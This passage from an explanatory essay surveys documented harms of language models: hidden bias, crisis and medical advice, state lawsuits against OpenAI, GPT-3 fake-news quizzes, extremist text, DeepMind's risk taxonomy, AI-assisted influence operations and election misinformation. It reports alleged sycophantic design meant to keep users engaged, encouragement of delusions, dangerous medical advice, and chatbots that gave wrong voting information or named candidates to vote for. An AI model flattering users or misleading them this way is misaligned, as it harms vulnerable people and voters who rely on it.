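Later models refuse openly prejudiced requests much more reliably, but this can hide remaining bias. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models that had been through this kind of training. Using an idea from psychology, they asked the models to pair words with social groups rather than give opinions about them. The models reproduced common stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. Newer ones have since replaced those models, so the result is better evidence of the training's limits than of bias in any current product.

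Since Nabla's test, chatbots have become better at handling the clearest cases of users in crisis. McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each, after clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer would be. None of the chatbots directly answered the questions in the highest risk category. But they did not reliably distinguish between the middle risk levels, where many real conversations probably fall.

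Medical advice remains a weak point. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and a study in Nature Medicine tested it on written cases. In more than half of the cases that needed emergency care, it told the patient to stay home, according to You Can Know Things' *New study shows ChatGPT Health failed to identify medical emergencies*.

The lawsuits against OpenAI make much broader claims, which the plaintiffs still have to prove. Florida sued in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, explain that the states' main allegation is that OpenAI deceived people, particularly parents, by presenting ChatGPT as safe. The complaints allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted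 or failed to discourage suicide and violence. Private plaintiffs filed four more suits on October 14. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want court orders changing how ChatGPT works, as well as penalties and damages.

The states also allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT flattering and seemingly emotional to keep people using it. If that is right, the problem is partly the reverse of the one in 2020, when GPT-3 had no training in what people like. A model trained on people's ratings learns to say what they like, and people often like to hear that they are right, which is dangerous when they are delusional or suicidal.

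OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", such as parental controls and break reminders, but that "no system can be perfect", according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also called for industry-wide policies. In August it had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger protections around suicide. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) points out that the incidents in the suits may all predate that release. But the week before the states sued, the watchdog group Common Sense Media reported that some of the new protections did not work as intended, and urged OpenAI to restrict the chatbot to adults until it could offer teenagers a safe one.

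## Misinformation and deliberate misuse

Language models can also do harm by producing false text. Someone who asks an honest question may get a hallucination, a false statement that the model presents as fact. Someone else may use the model to write false text that deceives other people. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes but will also write better propaganda.

### A quiz about news articles

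Brown and colleagues at OpenAI tested how convincing GPT-3's writing was before releasing it. They gave the model the titles and subtitles of 25 articles from the news site newser.com and had it write an article of about 200 words for each. They put three earlier news articles into the prompt, because otherwise GPT-3 often treated the opening sentence as a tweet and wrote replies to it.

About 80 people in the United States then took a quiz. Under each title they saw either the original article or GPT-3's, and they rated how likely it was that a human or a machine had written it. They could also answer "I don't know". The researchers excluded those answers and calculated how often the rest were correct, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

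The participants were right 52 percent of the time. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 49 to 54, so the result is compatible with guessing. Other groups took the same quiz with articles from smaller models, and scored 76 percent against the smallest and 55 percent against one with 13 billion parameters. To check that people were paying attention, one group got articles from a deliberately bad model, and scored 86 percent. The score against GPT-3 was still 52 percent with articles of about 500 words, even though longer articles should be easier to identify.

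GPT-3's most convincing article was about a split in the United Methodist Church over gay marriage. Readers correctly identified it as machine-written only 12 percent of the time. Although nobody had asked for false information, the article described an earlier split in 1968, when about a tenth of the church's members supposedly left to form the Evangelical United Brethren Church. This was a hallucination, as the Evangelical United Brethren merged with the Methodists that year.

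Brown and colleagues point out that false details can reveal that an article was written by a machine, since GPT-3 knew nothing about the events beyond the headline. However, participants in the quiz judged who had written each article, not whether it was true. The results are good evidence that GPT-3 could imitate the style of short news items well enough to pass a quick reading, but they don't show much about whether readers would have believed the articles or been persuaded by them.

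### Extremist text on request

A few months later, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) examined a more worrying use in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*. They worked at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, in a centre that studies terrorism and extremism, and OpenAI gave them access to GPT-3 through a programme for academics.

The centre had already found that people could use GPT-2 to write convincing extremist manifestos, but only after hours of further training, and a model trained on one ideology could not easily switch to another. With GPT-3, a few examples in the prompt were enough, and the user needed no technical knowledge. The model could imitate manifestos, forum discussions and question-and-answer exchanges, in more than one language.

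McGuffie and Newhouse considered OpenAI's safeguards strong. They worried more about copies of the technology without safeguards, which they thought extremists would probably manage to exploit. Their finding about ease of use is convincing, but it is weaker evidence that the technology would increase radicalisation. They relied on their own judgement that the text could help to radicalise people and did not test it on readers, and extremist forums had always had plenty of text written by people.

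### DeepMind's 21 risks

In December 2021 a large group led from the AI company DeepMind published a much broader survey. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas:

| Area | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | Stereotypes, abusive language |
| Information hazards | 3 | Leaking private data |
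| Misinformation harms | 3 | Bad medical or legal advice |
| Malicious uses | 4 | Disinformation, fraud, malicious code |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | Users trusting a human-like system too much |
| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Worse jobs, energy use |

Weidinger and colleagues intended the taxonomy as a plan for research. They marked each risk as "observed" or "anticipated" and asked where it originates, since knowing the source can help in finding a remedy. For example, a model can leak private data that was in its training text, so its builders can remove that data before training. They also called for better ways to measure the risks, and warned that reducing one can aggravate another, as had happened with toxicity filters.

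The two situations above reflect the taxonomy's distinction between misinformation and malicious use. The researchers trace misinformation partly to the statistical way models learn. Malicious use starts with a person's intentions, so more accurate training data wouldn't prevent it.

Two of the areas clearly match concerns in the published summaries of Hutson's feature. The toxic output and biased data mentioned in the podcast notes belong to the first area, and "dangerous" output fits the third, which includes bad medical advice. The standfirst says the AI has no understanding of what it's saying. That concern is closest to the fifth area, because people who believe a system understands may rely on it too much. Malicious use matches only if "dangerous" output includes text that someone deliberately sought.

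This overlap doesn't mean that the feature influenced the taxonomy. The feature appeared about halfway through the DeepMind group's work, which ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021.

According to the taxonomy, language models could make disinformation "cheaper and more effective". The prediction about cost has held up better than the one about effectiveness.

### Two campaigns in 2026

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 8, 2026) described a Russian and an Iranian campaign whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned.

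The Russian operators ran a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that they recruited local people who apparently did not know whom they were working for and who produced much of the published research. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. They mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw fact-checks and official denials.

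One of their schemes reached Europe. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators said they had impersonated an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported that one such event took place. A Polish news report followed, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament later suggested barring people who professed support for Bandera from entering Poland. OpenAI thought this might be the widest-reaching influence operation it had found.

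It is hard to say how much ChatGPT contributed to this. The operators mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, and AI-generated fakes were a minority of the work. Those reports may exaggerate the campaign's reach, because the operators had reason to impress their bosses and sometimes took credit for events they had not caused.

The Iranian campaign relied on AI much more. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to write pitches to editors and polish long articles, mostly about the war between the United States and Iran. About a dozen outlets, one with almost 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. The operators also generated batches of social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes, views or replies.

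### Whether writing was ever the obstacle

Some people who track propaganda had argued well before this that the early fears were overstated. Ben Nimmo of OpenAI argued in 2024, LAist reported, that AI helps propagandists write more and translate better, but that their main problem is distribution. They still have to get the text in front of people in a way that seems credible. If distribution is the main obstacle, making text easier to produce helps them very little.

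A good deal of evidence supports this. OpenAI's *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024) found that the company's services had not significantly increased the audience of the campaigns it had shut down. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* describes AI-enabled operations that mass-produced low-quality, provocative posts and got minimal engagement. In August 2026 OpenAI reported on another Russian campaign, which had built a website of copied academic work and an index of national "sovereignty" that favored Russia. Even this elaborate campaign seems to have reached relatively small audiences. The Iranian comments also fit this pattern.

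Much of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in the conclusion and can report only on campaigns that used its products and got caught. Its account records would not include propagandists who run a model on their own computers, which is close to what worried McGuffie and Newhouse.

The argument also separates writing from distribution, but the Iranian articles suggest that the two are connected. An editor who accepts an article gives it an audience and credibility, and editors are more likely to accept good prose. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI helped the Iranians produce language authentic enough for legitimate outlets, which a similar operation "would have struggled a lot more with" a few years earlier. One of the fake journalists posted in a section of the American site Daily Kos that is open to anyone, so not every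 placement needed an editor's approval. But the Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, published at least 21 articles under four of the invented names.

The fear that AI propaganda will succeed through sheer volume looks overstated so far. There is better support for the narrower worry that AI helps people with poor English and no reputation get past the editors who used to stop them. OpenAI found that campaigns that placed stories in established media appeared to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

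### Wrong answers to honest questions

Chatbots can give misinformation directly to people who ask them questions, so no one has to distribute it. In a Pew survey cited by McQue (2026) in the NPR story *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, about half of American adults said they use chatbots, and about 42 percent of those users search for information with them.

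The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good ran the largest test of such answers before the November 2026 midterm elections. Its founder, Gardner (2026), describes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* how researchers took common searches from Google's autocomplete suggestions and entered them word for word into seven AI products. By late October, they had collected more than 150,000 answers covering 63 close races.

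In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact. In 5.9 percent, the error could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline or going to vote on the wrong day. On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three, Microsoft's Copilot in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. When the questions were asked in Spanish, 32 percent of attempts ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English.

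OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic told McQue that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. Ordinary voters don't use that interface, but the nonprofit says it got comparable results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections.

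The test counts both errors a chatbot invents and errors it repeats from a source, such as last year's deadline from an old web page, so these figures are not quite hallucination rates.

Other tests have produced very different numbers. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a Forum AI study in which nearly 36 percent of four chatbots' answers about elections contained at least one factual error. Different questions and graders could explain much of the gap. The length of the answers could also matter, because a longer answer has more chances to include an error. If each statement has a 3 percent chance of being wrong, independently of the rest, an answer with five statements contains an error 14 percent of the time (1 − 0.97⁵), and an answer with fifteen statements does so 37 percent of the time.

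For the same reason, it is hard to measure progress by comparing studies. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* found in 2024 that testers rated about half of the answers from five models as inaccurate, including a statement that Californians could vote by text message. States United's *AI and Elections*, published before the 2026 midterms, found that accuracy was improving but that ChatGPT and Google's AI still gave incomplete and inconsistent answers.

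Chatbots can spread propaganda by mistake when they repeat planted stories to people who asked in good faith. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), chatbots debunked false narratives about three-quarters of the time. One expert said a teacher would be "ecstatic" if that share of a class did as well with a traditional search engine.

Search is probably the right comparison for voters too. Yamil Velez, a Columbia University political scientist who has studied how well AI persuades voters, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that a year earlier he would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but that the AI tools were becoming more accurate. He still thought they probably favoured the more vocal candidates. When NPR pushed five chatbots to say whom to vote for, four produced a list.
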